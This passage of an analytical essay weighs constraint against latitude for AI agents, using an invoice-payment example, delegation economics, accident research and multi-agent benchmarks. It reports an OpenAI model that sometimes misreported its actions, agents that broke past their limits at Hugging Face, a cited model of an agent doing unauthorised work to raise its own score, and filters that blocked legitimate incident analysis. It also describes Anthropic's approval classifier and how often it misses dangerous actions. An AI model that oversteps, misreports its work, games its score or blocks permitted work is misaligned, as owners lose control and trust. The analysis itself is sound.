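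Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Her remark fits the worked example if training had only lowered the model's threshold for pressing on. But Rai also reports that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, which a lower threshold wouldn't explain.

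OpenAI says that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra may have had better judgement, or it may only have stopped sooner. To tell which, a buyer would need to know how often each model overstepped and how often it stopped before finishing work it was allowed to do. If a developer publishes only the rate of overstepping, a model that only stops sooner can appear to have better judgement.

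### When limits get in the way

The Hugging Face incident also includes a clear failure from too much constraint. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

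The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, ran it on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A smaller company with no such model ready might have had to do the work by hand while the attacker was still in its systems. Hugging Face rightly doesn't treat this as an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A filter that let through everyone who claimed to be a defender would let attackers through too, so this one needed better information about who was asking.

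Constraints can also fail because people stop paying attention to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, an arrangement like the strictest of IMDA's four. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this "purposefully conservative". Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented, perhaps because they look harder at a plan than at a single command, or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

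Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when they could lose their own work. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing software to replace most approvals. But even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

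Too many approval requests can also drive users to remove the limits. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Dekker describes the same pattern in human work, where rules written for the worst case don't match what people usually do, so people are under constant pressure to ignore them. A company that requires approval for everything may have less control than one that requires it only for a few important actions.

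### Measuring both errors

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe and decides whether to block each one. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic had measured both kinds of error in an earlier version, which provides a rare real example of the trade-off in the hypothetical table.

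The earlier version worked in two stages. A quick check, designed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower check then reviewed the actions the quick check had blocked. Together, the two checks stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones.

These percentages matter a lot in long jobs, because the agent has to stop and return to the user after 20 blocks in a session or three in a row. The quick check alone would block about 20 of every 235 harmless actions, while the full system would block about 20 of every 5,000. If an agent is running overnight with nobody to ask, reaching the limit ends the job. But a single needless block usually does little harm, because the agent learns why the action was blocked and can try something safer.

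Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. That seems reasonable for ordinary programming, but it would be harder to justify for payments. The 17% miss rate is also very uncertain. It comes from about nine misses in only 52 overeager actions, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some work isn't permission to erase its history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good, so it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. The experiment with testers suggests that these reviews will work better if there are few of them.

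### Why the costs of constraint are harder to see

A failure to adapt can be harder to investigate than a bad adaptation, which usually leaves evidence such as a deleted file or an angry supplier. The only sign that an agent failed to adapt may be an invoice in a queue, and nobody can be sure what would have happened if the agent had acted. Most refusals get less attention than Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters, which happened during a famous break-in and made a headline in Fortune (2026).

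Companies also tend to collect evidence of only one kind of error. Anthropic's internal log records agents' misbehaviour. When the company compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, it started with sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is useful evidence about harm, but a sample of flagged sessions can't be used to estimate how often agents abandoned work they should have finished.

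Even when people know what problems a constraint causes, they may not report them. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which their goals conflicted. For example, requesting land to train on involved a lot of paperwork and took at least two weeks. The squadron got round this by putting all the necessary information on a single page, which was within the rules and saved a great deal of time.

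The researchers found that such routines either fitted within the rules or stayed hidden from people outside the unit. Members passed them on informally, with no sign that anyone had tested them for new risks or that the wider organisation had learned from them. Headquarters could therefore believe that its procedures worked well, even though the squadron was improvising to make up for their defects. The researchers chose this squadron because it seemed good at finding such solutions, so other units may have fewer of them.

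Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely*, describe two views of rules that help to explain the silence. In one, rules are limits that managers impose, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, competence largely means adapting rules to varied situations. An employee who takes the second view has little reason to report a workaround to a manager who takes the first. Similarly, a clerk in the invoice process might deal with every invoice the agent rejects and never mention that most of the rejections were pointless.

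Public accounts of agents going wrong therefore probably exaggerate the risks of latitude relative to those of constraint. Some biases have the opposite effect. An agent may often exceed its instructions without doing harm, and nobody will notice. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of the behaviour that led to the July attack, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Companies that sell agents also have a commercial reason to publicise the drawbacks of interruptions. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose to use it, and more productive teams may be more likely to do so.

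Constraint tends to cause many small losses, while latitude occasionally causes a very large one, so comparing the number of cases would be misleading even if people reported them all. Comparing the total losses would be better, but companies rarely publish them. For instance, METR could count the agents' messages, but OpenAI says only that its pause in training and its security work afterwards came at a significant cost.

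In the worked example, the loose setting was cheaper if a missed adaptation cost more than 5.8 times as much as a needless departure. Suppose the company hears about every needless departure but only one in four missed adaptations. It would then estimate the break-even ratio at about 23 and keep the strict setting in many cases where the loose one was cheaper. It could correct for this by checking what the delay cost for a random sample of the invoices that the procedure held up.

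## When is discretion worth more than a fixed rule?

Economists call a simple version of the designer's choice the delegation problem. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with introducing it in 1977. A principal, such as the company that receives the invoices, decides which actions to permit. An agent who knows the situation better, but wants something slightly different, then picks one of them. In the usual version, the principal can't pay or fine the agent according to what it chooses. That fits software well, since an invoice agent isn't paid.

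### The standard case

Suppose suppliers often claim extra costs from the company, and the fair payment for each claim is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The agent can work out the fair amount, but the company would have to investigate every claim itself to do so. The agent also favours suppliers and, if free to choose, would pay £200 more than the fair amount on each claim.

In the standard model, £1,000 is scaled to 1, so the fair amount lies between 0 and 1 and the agent aims too high by b = 0.2. The loss on each claim is the square of the error, so overpaying by £200 is four times as bad as overpaying by £100, and as bad as underpaying by £200.

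If the company fixes the payment in advance, its best choice is the average fair amount, £500. The average loss is then the variance of the fair amounts, 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent has full discretion, every payment is £200 too high, and the loss is b² = 0.040.

The company can do better than either by letting the agent choose any amount up to a cap of 1 − b, or £800. The average loss then has two parts:

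- When the fair amount is below £600, the agent still pays £200 too much. This happens in a share 1 − 2b of cases and contributes (1 − 2b)b².
- When the fair amount is above £600, the agent wants to pay more than £800 and has to stop there. The errors run evenly from £200 too much to £200 too little, which contributes (2/3)b³.

The total is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029 when b is 0.2.

A cap of £800 is best because it equals the average fair amount among the claims it affects, which run from £600 to £1,000. A cap of £900 would affect claims from £700 to £1,000, where the average is only £850, so the company would gain by lowering it. A minimum payment would achieve nothing, because the agent would never choose to pay too little.

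| Agent wants to overpay by | Fixed payment of £500 | Full discretion | Discretion up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| £200 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| £300 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| £400 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| £500 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A company that compared only full discretion with a fixed payment would choose the fixed payment once the agent overpaid by more than about £289. An agent with a cap would still do better than the fixed payment. That advantage disappears when the overpayment reaches £500, because the best cap is then also £500 and the agent always pays exactly that.

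The result doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the agent's bias change with the situation. A continuous range of permitted choices remained best unless the bias changed a lot, in which case offering only two options was better. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, analysed the problem more generally and found that a range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

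When an agent makes two decisions, the company may be able to give it more freedom by limiting them jointly instead of separately. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example in which the agent's bias on each decision is 2/3, too large to allow any discretion if the company treated the decisions separately. The best arrangement fixes their sum and lets the agent choose the split. An agent that wants to overpay two suppliers by the same amount has no reason to favour either, so the company could give it a fixed budget for both and still benefit from what the agent knows about the suppliers.

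The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows the fair amount. Ball and Gao show that when agents have to make an effort to find out, it can be worthwhile to forbid the choice an uninformed agent would like best. A clerk who can't settle every claim for a comfortable £700 has more reason to phone the warehouse. It is less clear that a language model would respond to this incentive, since the agents that guessed column names without opening the table don't seem to have weighed the effort of checking.

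### Agents that are erratic as well as biased

A language model may also pay different amounts on two identical claims. If its payments vary randomly around its target with variance s², the average loss under full discretion becomes b² + s². Full discretion then beats an exactly executed fixed payment only if b² + s² is below 1/12. For an agent that overpays by £200 on average, full discretion is better only if the standard deviation of its random errors is below about £208.

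In this comparison, 1/12 measures how varied the cases are, b measures how far the agent's aim departs from the owner's, and s measures how erratic the agent is. Developers may be able to reduce b and s, but the variety comes from the work itself. If fair payments ran only from £450 to £550, a fixed £500 would be wrong by about £29 on average (again taking the square root of the average squared error), and even a perfectly steady agent would do better only if its bias were below £29. This is why the company gains so little from letting an agent vary how it records payments.

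*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of real models in much the same way, into squared bias and variance. The researchers usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times, on tests that included science questions and programming. The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among runs on the same question, the share was higher in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

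The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old, and none of the tasks involved paying anyone. But separating bias from variance is useful because they need different remedies. A cap limits the harm from an agent that reliably overpays. For an erratic agent, the company could average several estimates. With b = 0.2 and s = 0.25, the loss under full discretion is 0.103, which is worse than the fixed payment. Averaging three independent estimates would cut it to 0.061. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, though, and it works only on estimates, not on actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

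### What it costs to write the rule

The delegation model assumes that writing and applying a fixed rule takes no effort. Legal scholars, who have given that effort more attention, distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. For an invoice agent, "pay £2.10 a box" is a rule and "pay what is fair" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to settle their content in advance, while standards usually take more effort to apply, because people have to work out what they require in each case.

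Suppose code for one step of the invoice process takes 40 hours to write and test, and saves 0.05 hours (three minutes) per case compared with having an agent decide and a clerk review the decision. The code saves as much time as it took to write and test after 40/0.05 = 800 cases. If it handles unusual cases badly and the resulting complaints add an average of 0.02 hours of work per case, the net saving falls to 0.03 hours and the break-even point rises to about 1,333 cases.

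The code also has to last until it breaks even. At 100 cases a month, reaching 800 cases takes eight months, so code that needs a complete rewrite every six months never does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point about regulating technology, where a rule that is clear in advance becomes a drawback if conditions change faster than anyone can revise the rule.

Letting a model draft the code could reduce the 40 hours. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) proposes this for work on websites, and *Progressive Crystallization* proposes something similar for work that agents have already done successfully. If a person needed only four hours to check the draft, the break-even point would be 80 cases.

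A written rule saves people no work if it leaves the decision for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote rules about what an agent could do, but most of the rules required the agent to ask for permission. People still had to make those decisions while the agent was working, and they often approved actions that went beyond their original requests.

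### When the company doesn't know the bias

The calculation is harder than the £200 figure suggests, because the causes of divergence are hard to quantify. A human manager may overspend to increase their own influence, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that a software agent has no such interests and attributes the divergence to gaps in the agent's instructions and information. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without solving anything. An agent may also act on a supplier's web page that the company has never seen and wouldn't have trusted.

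Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows an AI system's bias. They prove that handing over every possible decision makes sense only if the system's values are almost perfectly aligned with one's own. Handing over a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less alignment, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. They add that a more capable agent may also face different decisions than its owner would have. For example, an invoice agent with permission to negotiate may get into disputes that a clerk would never have started.

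*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) explains why the company can't rely on the agent to report its own bias when setting the cap. The company would want a tighter cap for a more biased agent, so a biased agent would do better by claiming to be less biased. Under the paper's conditions, the best the company can do is set a single cap whose squared distance from the highest possible fair amount equals the average squared bias.

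Suppose the agent is equally likely to aim for the fair payment or for £400 more. Its average bias is still £200, but its average squared bias is 0.08, so the cap should be about £717 instead of £800. The average loss is 0.083 with a fixed payment, 0.080 with full discretion and 0.044 with the £717 cap. A limit can therefore be especially valuable when the company doesn't know which kind of agent it has.

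A company new to a market may also not know how often large and small claims will turn up. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the arrangement with the smallest worst-case loss. If the company doesn't randomize, full discretion achieves this whenever b is at most 1/2, with a worst-case loss of b². But a cap of 1 − b has the same worst-case loss and did better on average in the standard case, so the company has little reason to leave out the cap.

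Adding randomness to the rule can improve on this. The best rule He and colleagues find always offers a low default payment, forbids amounts slightly above it, and sometimes allows a higher range whose limits are drawn at random. The gap stops the agent from paying slightly more than the default without good reason. With b = 0.2, though, the worst-case loss falls only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which would hardly justify having to explain to suppliers that their payments depend partly on chance. The gain is larger at b = 0.5, where the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

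He and colleagues also show that a company that knows only the largest bias the agent might have can design the rule for that bias and keep the same guarantee. The company still has to know the direction of the bias, because a cap doesn't stop an agent from paying too little. People may also misjudge how large the bias could be. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports evidence that people project human preferences, including their own, onto AI systems.

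### Very large losses and limits that don't hold

The standard model is least reliable about rare disasters. Suppose the agent overpays by £200 on 999 claims out of 1,000 and by £10,000 on the other. With errors measured in thousands of pounds, the squared error on that one claim is 100, which adds about 0.1 to the average. The loss from full discretion rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the fixed payment becomes the better choice. An £800 cap enforced by the payment software would remove almost all of the extra loss by preventing the £10,000 mistake. If a single mistake could bankrupt the company, an average over 1,000 claims would be the wrong measure.

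A company can also limit how many cases the agent influences. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI system that advises on which patients to treat and may be trying to help or to do harm. Its advice has to agree with what doctors already know about each group of patients, but a harmful system can still mislead them about individuals. If 25% of patients need treatment, and the system receives only one piece of information that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The same limit means that a helpful system can do very little good. The harmful system is deliberately extreme, but a thief who writes a convincing email can make an honest invoice agent behave much the same way.

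All of these calculations assume that the agent stays within its limits, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner who decides how much capacity to give an AI agent but can't enforce how the agent uses it. The agent uses some of it for an unauthorised task that raises its own score. Such an owner can't rely on a cap and can only give the agent less capacity.

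People can get round a limit too. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers someone who describes their situation to a software agent, which then acts for them. If a limit stops the agent from taking the best action after an honest description, then either no description will get the agent to take that action, or the person has a reason to describe the situation falsely. With the £800 cap, a clerk who knows that a supplier deserves £950 might split the claim into two of £475. To prevent this, the payment software would have to add up all the claims from the same delivery, which would leave the supplier £150 short.

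## Which tasks and couplings favour constraint, and which favour latitude?

The delegation model treats each decision on its own, but in most work an error at one step carries into the next. If the invoice agent misreads a bank account number, the harm depends on whether a later step would catch the mistake before payment. How much latitude a step can safely have therefore depends partly on the steps around it.

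### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems by coupling and by interactive complexity, the extent to which a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. He calls interactions linear when their effects follow an expected sequence.

*Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (Shoults, 2013) gives everyday examples of coupling and linearity. A car engine is tightly coupled because a change in one part immediately affects the parts around it. Fish in an aquarium are loosely coupled, since one may die before the others notice. An assembly line is linear even if it has 10,000 components, while a single event can affect the stock market in many unexpected ways.

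Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where both dimensions caused trouble at once. A *Book Review* of his work, written for a university course, describes four failures within the first 13 seconds. Two cooling pumps stopped. The emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. (An agent misreads a similar signal when it takes "sent" from its email tool to mean that the supplier has read the message.) The operators followed standard procedure and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, although the reactor needed more. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes.

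Perrow argues from such cases that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs local discretion and central coordination, and that each tends to undermine the other. The people closest to the trouble need discretion because no procedure covers every combination of faults in a complex system. But when the system is also tightly coupled, one operator's improvisation immediately changes the conditions for everyone else, so somebody has to coordinate the responses centrally. Perrow calls accidents in these systems "normal", meaning inevitable in the long run but not necessarily frequent.

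| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams and railways: central control | Nuclear and chemical plants: central control and local discretion, which conflict |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines and post offices: either will do | Universities and research firms: local discretion |

The packaging supplier's ordinary invoice is linear. The invoice after the flood is much more complex, because the procedure for handling a new price and the procedure for handling a new bank account both rely on the same contact, whose phone is dead. It is also tightly coupled, because the packing line will soon run out of boxes.

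Armies face a similar choice. After the First World War, the French army planned its artillery fire in advance and kept its units to rigid corridors of movement. The German army had let squads and platoons look for weak points themselves. Shoults thinks commanders should choose between detailed and broad orders by judging how complex and tightly coupled an operation is. He supports this with history and theory in a paper he wrote as a student at the US Army War College, and recommends that the army develop the theory into a practical tool.

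### Can an organisation have both?

Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, manage to combine central control with local discretion. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but La Porte and Consolini reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a carrier could delay or divert its aircraft if conditions looked bad. On this view, the examples support Perrow, because their designers had loosened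 the coupling. Dulac and colleagues also say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

Leveson has her own method to promote, but the objection is strong. It also explains why sailors can safely have the authority to abort a landing. They can't order one, and aborting usually only causes a delay. The company could likewise let its agent hold any payment but never release money to an unconfirmed account. This works less well for the flooded supplier, because holding the payment past Friday may stop the packing line.

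Local discretion can also fail when each decision looks sensible on its own. Dulac and colleagues cite Rasmussen's analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo and timetables didn't know how their decisions affected one another. Similarly, an agent that resolves queries quickly and another that pays promptly could together cause a failure.

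Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, though. Perrow argues that extra safeguards add complexity and may themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard or loosening the coupling. Perrow (1999) came to a similar conclusion in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*. He recommends splitting such systems into units connected by monitored links, and accepts that this is less efficient.

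A system's place in the table is therefore partly a design choice. If the company waits a day before paying into any new account, its payments become more loosely coupled to its supplier records, and it can give the agent more latitude in gathering information for those records.

### Avoiding, managing or embracing risk

Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Approaches to Safety*, start from the work people do and the conditions they do it in. They compare a climber who refuses to go up unless conditions are perfect, a team that prepares carefully for a dangerous rock face, and a climber who relies on skill to deal with whatever happens. They find these three attitudes across whole industries:

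- Ultra-safe work avoids risk. Examples include airlines, nuclear power, medical laboratories and blood transfusion. Regulators and supervisors hold most of the power, and staff follow practised routines even in emergencies.
- High-reliability work manages risk. Firefighters, ships' crews and teams doing scheduled surgery follow procedures but adapt them when the change makes sense to the group and everyone hears about it.
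- Ultra-adaptive work embraces risk. Deep-sea fishing, combat and the treatment of severe injuries depend on the judgement of experts, who have few procedures and learn mainly by working beside other experts.

Amalberti's *Patient Safety, Present and Future* places occupations on a scale of fatal risk from one in a hundred to one in a million. Himalayan mountaineering and professional fishing are towards the dangerous end, and scheduled flights are at the safe end. The positions are approximate, and a climb, a fishing season and a flight involve very different amounts of exposure.

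Within each model, the safest operators have about a tenth as many accidents as the least safe. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing vary by a factor of four between French ship owners and a factor of nine worldwide. Airlines had 0.63 accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African countries, according to industry figures from 2011. A fishing company can therefore become much safer without changing its model, but Vincent and Amalberti suspect that beyond some limit it would have to change the work itself.

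Airlines are safe partly because they refuse to fly in dangerous conditions, as they did during the Icelandic eruption of 2010, so the scale alone doesn't show that stricter procedures make work safer. Refusing those conditions leaves a finite list of difficult situations, and an airline can write and rehearse a procedure for nearly all of them. A fishing skipper who did the same would stay in harbour on some of his most profitable days.

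Excluding difficult cases can also make a fixed workflow look better than it is. Suppose a workflow processes 900 of the company's 1,000 invoices with 99.5% accuracy and sends the other 100, which are difficult, to a clerk who gets 90% of them right. The workflow makes 4.5 errors and the clerk makes 10, for a total of 14.5. A self-directing agent that handles all 1,000 with 98.5% accuracy makes 15. The agent's error rate is three times the workflow's, but the company has almost the same number of errors either way.

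One organisation can need all three models. In a hospital, the pharmacy and the radiotherapy department follow highly standardised procedures. Ordinary wards use protocols but rely on professional judgement too, and emergency surgeons adapt from hour to hour. Vincent and Amalberti add that even the most adaptive departments depend on a core of procedures, so surgeons who can change the order of operations still have to follow the handwashing procedure.

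The right model can also change with conditions. An emergency surgery team may work in the high-reliability way on a Tuesday morning but have to improvise much more on a Sunday night, when it is short-staffed and has no laboratory. Fighter pilots follow something close to the ultra-safe model in peacetime and the adaptive one in war, and some find it hard to return to peacetime rules. Software can switch an agent's permissions instantly, but someone or something has to recognise that conditions have changed.

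In a conference abstract, Amalberti argues that the requirements of the task should determine the model, so imposing one that doesn't fit is counterproductive. An organisation can either change the requirements or improve its work within the existing model. Many hospitals, for instance, have the same teams do scheduled and emergency surgery on the same day, and the emergencies constantly disrupt the schedule. Vincent and Amalberti recommend separate teams, which would let both kinds of surgery follow a more orderly routine. A company could separate disputed invoices from routine ones for the same reason.

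### How variation spreads through the invoice process

FRAM, Hollnagel's method for mapping a system's functions, allows a finer analysis than sorting whole departments. An analyst first asks how each function's output may vary in timing (early, late or not at all) and precision (vague or slightly wrong), and then whether the next function damps the variation, passes it on or amplifies it. Latitude usually does little harm where later functions damp the variation, and a lot where they amplify it.

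If the agent misreads an invoice amount of £840 as £480, the matching step catches the error by comparing the amount with the purchase order. It can't catch a misread account number, because the order doesn't include the supplier's bank account, so that error shows up later as an apparent change of bank details. The matching step therefore damps errors in one output of the invoice-reading function and passes on errors in another.

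When an agent matches an invoice to an order, a false mismatch leads to an unnecessary query, which takes a little time. A false match is worse, because the agent skips the query and goes on towards payment. It might decide, for instance, that slightly larger boxes at £2.30 are close enough to the ones on the order. A designer can let the agent search for the right order however it likes, but should be more careful about letting it decide what counts as a match.

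When an agent is resolving a mismatch, its route can vary a lot without doing harm. It might search a public register, ask the warehouse what arrived, or find another phone number for the old supplier. Timing matters much more, since a reply that would be useful on Friday may be worthless once the packing line has stopped. Precision matters too. If the agent learns only that the sister firm exists but reports that the supplier has "confirmed" the invoice, later steps will treat a guess as a fact.

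When an agent updates a supplier's details, acting too early is more dangerous than acting too late. If it changes the bank account before anyone has confirmed the new one, the payment step can send the whole sum to a thief. The wrong account also stays on file, so when the thief sends another invoice next month, the account check that should expose the fraud will find a match and make the invoice look legitimate.

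No later step corrects a payment to the wrong account, and the books will record it accurately. Paying an ordinary invoice a few hours late does little harm, but after the flood a late payment could hold up the remaining 300 boxes.

Recording the payment the next morning is usually good enough. But if the supplier sends the same invoice twice that evening, the matching step finds no record of the earlier payment, and the company may pay again. The last function in one case is therefore coupled to the second function in another, which is hard to see in a list of six steps.

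The "resonance" in FRAM's name refers to ordinary variations that reinforce one another. Suppliers sometimes write from new addresses, change banks, miss phone calls or ask for quick payment, and most invoices are below the £5,000 approval limit. None of these is alarming alone, but together they give a thief a good chance of getting paid. A check on the combination would be more useful than a rule against any one of them, although a designer has to anticipate it.

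FRAM is good for finding such links, but it doesn't provide probabilities. Two analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether a step damps an error or passes it on. The company would need to examine real invoices to find out who was right.

### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose the agent gets each of the six steps right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets all six right in 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, of cases. If damping takes the form of a check after each step that catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and all six steps are right in 0.998⁶, or 98.8%, of cases. Out of 1,000 invoices, the number with an error falls from about 114 to about 12.

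Checks can also delay correct work. If each check wrongly stops 2% of correct outputs, the checks will hold up about 11% of faultless invoices. The company might accept these delays before a payment, but probably not before a bookkeeping entry that someone can easily correct.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they aren't, either the company or the thief could benefit. Errors may cluster in the same invoices. In the extreme case, they all fall on the same 2% of invoices, and the other 98% go through perfectly without any checks. The 88.6% figure is then too low overall but far too high for the difficult invoices, where every step goes wrong.

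Independence between the agent and its checker matters more. Suppose the checker is a copy of the same model and shares a third of the agent's blind spots. It catches none of the errors in those blind spots and nine in ten of the rest. The error rate per step is then 0.8%, and the share of faultless invoices falls from 98.8% to 95.3%. If the checker shared every blind spot, the six checks the company paid for would catch nothing, and the share of faultless invoices would drop back to 88.6%.

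Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner near Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once. Three engines should protect against the failure of one, but the mechanics had left the seals off the oil plugs of all three. A second model that reads the same forged email as the first is a similarly poor safeguard. A phone call to a number the company already trusts is a better check because it relies on different evidence.

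A process can also fail when every part does what it should. The Mars Polar Lander crashed after its legs unfolded during descent and produced a false signal. As its specification required, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Neither the legs nor the software malfunctioned, so testing each part separately against its specification would not have revealed the problem. The 98.8% figure likewise covers only errors within the steps. The agent might read the email correctly, confirm that the boxes arrived and stay below the payment limit, but still pay a thief who had copied the real firm's invoice.

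### When agents depend on one another

Some companies divide a job among several agents, which creates new couplings. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from the Gradient Institute, treats cascading reliability failures and communication failures between agents as problems that need separate analysis. In a cascade, one agent's error becomes another agent's input. But information can also be lost between two agents that both work well. For instance, the agent that contacts suppliers may write "account not yet confirmed", and a summary for the payment agent may shorten this to "account confirmed".

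*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive measurements. It compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using the same tools and a similar computing budget. In independent teams, each agent worked alone and software simply joined the results. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

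| Task | Single agent's average score | Relative change with a team, from worst arrangement to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

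Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study company filings while another reads about regulation and a third looks at operations. Making an object in the computer game Minecraft may take only three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. Kim and colleagues found teams that assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Messages between the agents also used up part of a fixed budget that a single agent could have used for the task.

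These results fit the idea that coupling matters separately from complexity. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and the Minecraft task similar complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419), but teams did far better on financial analysis and far worse on the Minecraft task. They attribute the difference to the Minecraft task's strict sequence. But they arrived at this explanation after examining the runs, and their complexity score was already supposed to reflect how far steps depend on one another. The explanation would be more convincing if someone rated new tasks first and then predicted which ones suited a team.

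Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. This factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run, and not the increase in wrong answers. Averaged over all six benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, which is only 1.18 times the single-agent rate. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between teams, the error factor did not significantly predict performance on its own.

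*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a mathematical limit on how errors build up. In its model, n agents each do a separate subtask and make independent errors, and one surviving error spoils the result. A team is then at most n times as likely to fail as one agent doing one subtask. With six agents and a 2% error rate, this ratio is 5.7, and it falls to 0.6 if a central checker catches nine errors in ten. Teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had no more than four agents, so the limit for them would be 4. Both reported figures are above 4, so they can't be measuring the ratio that the theorem limits.

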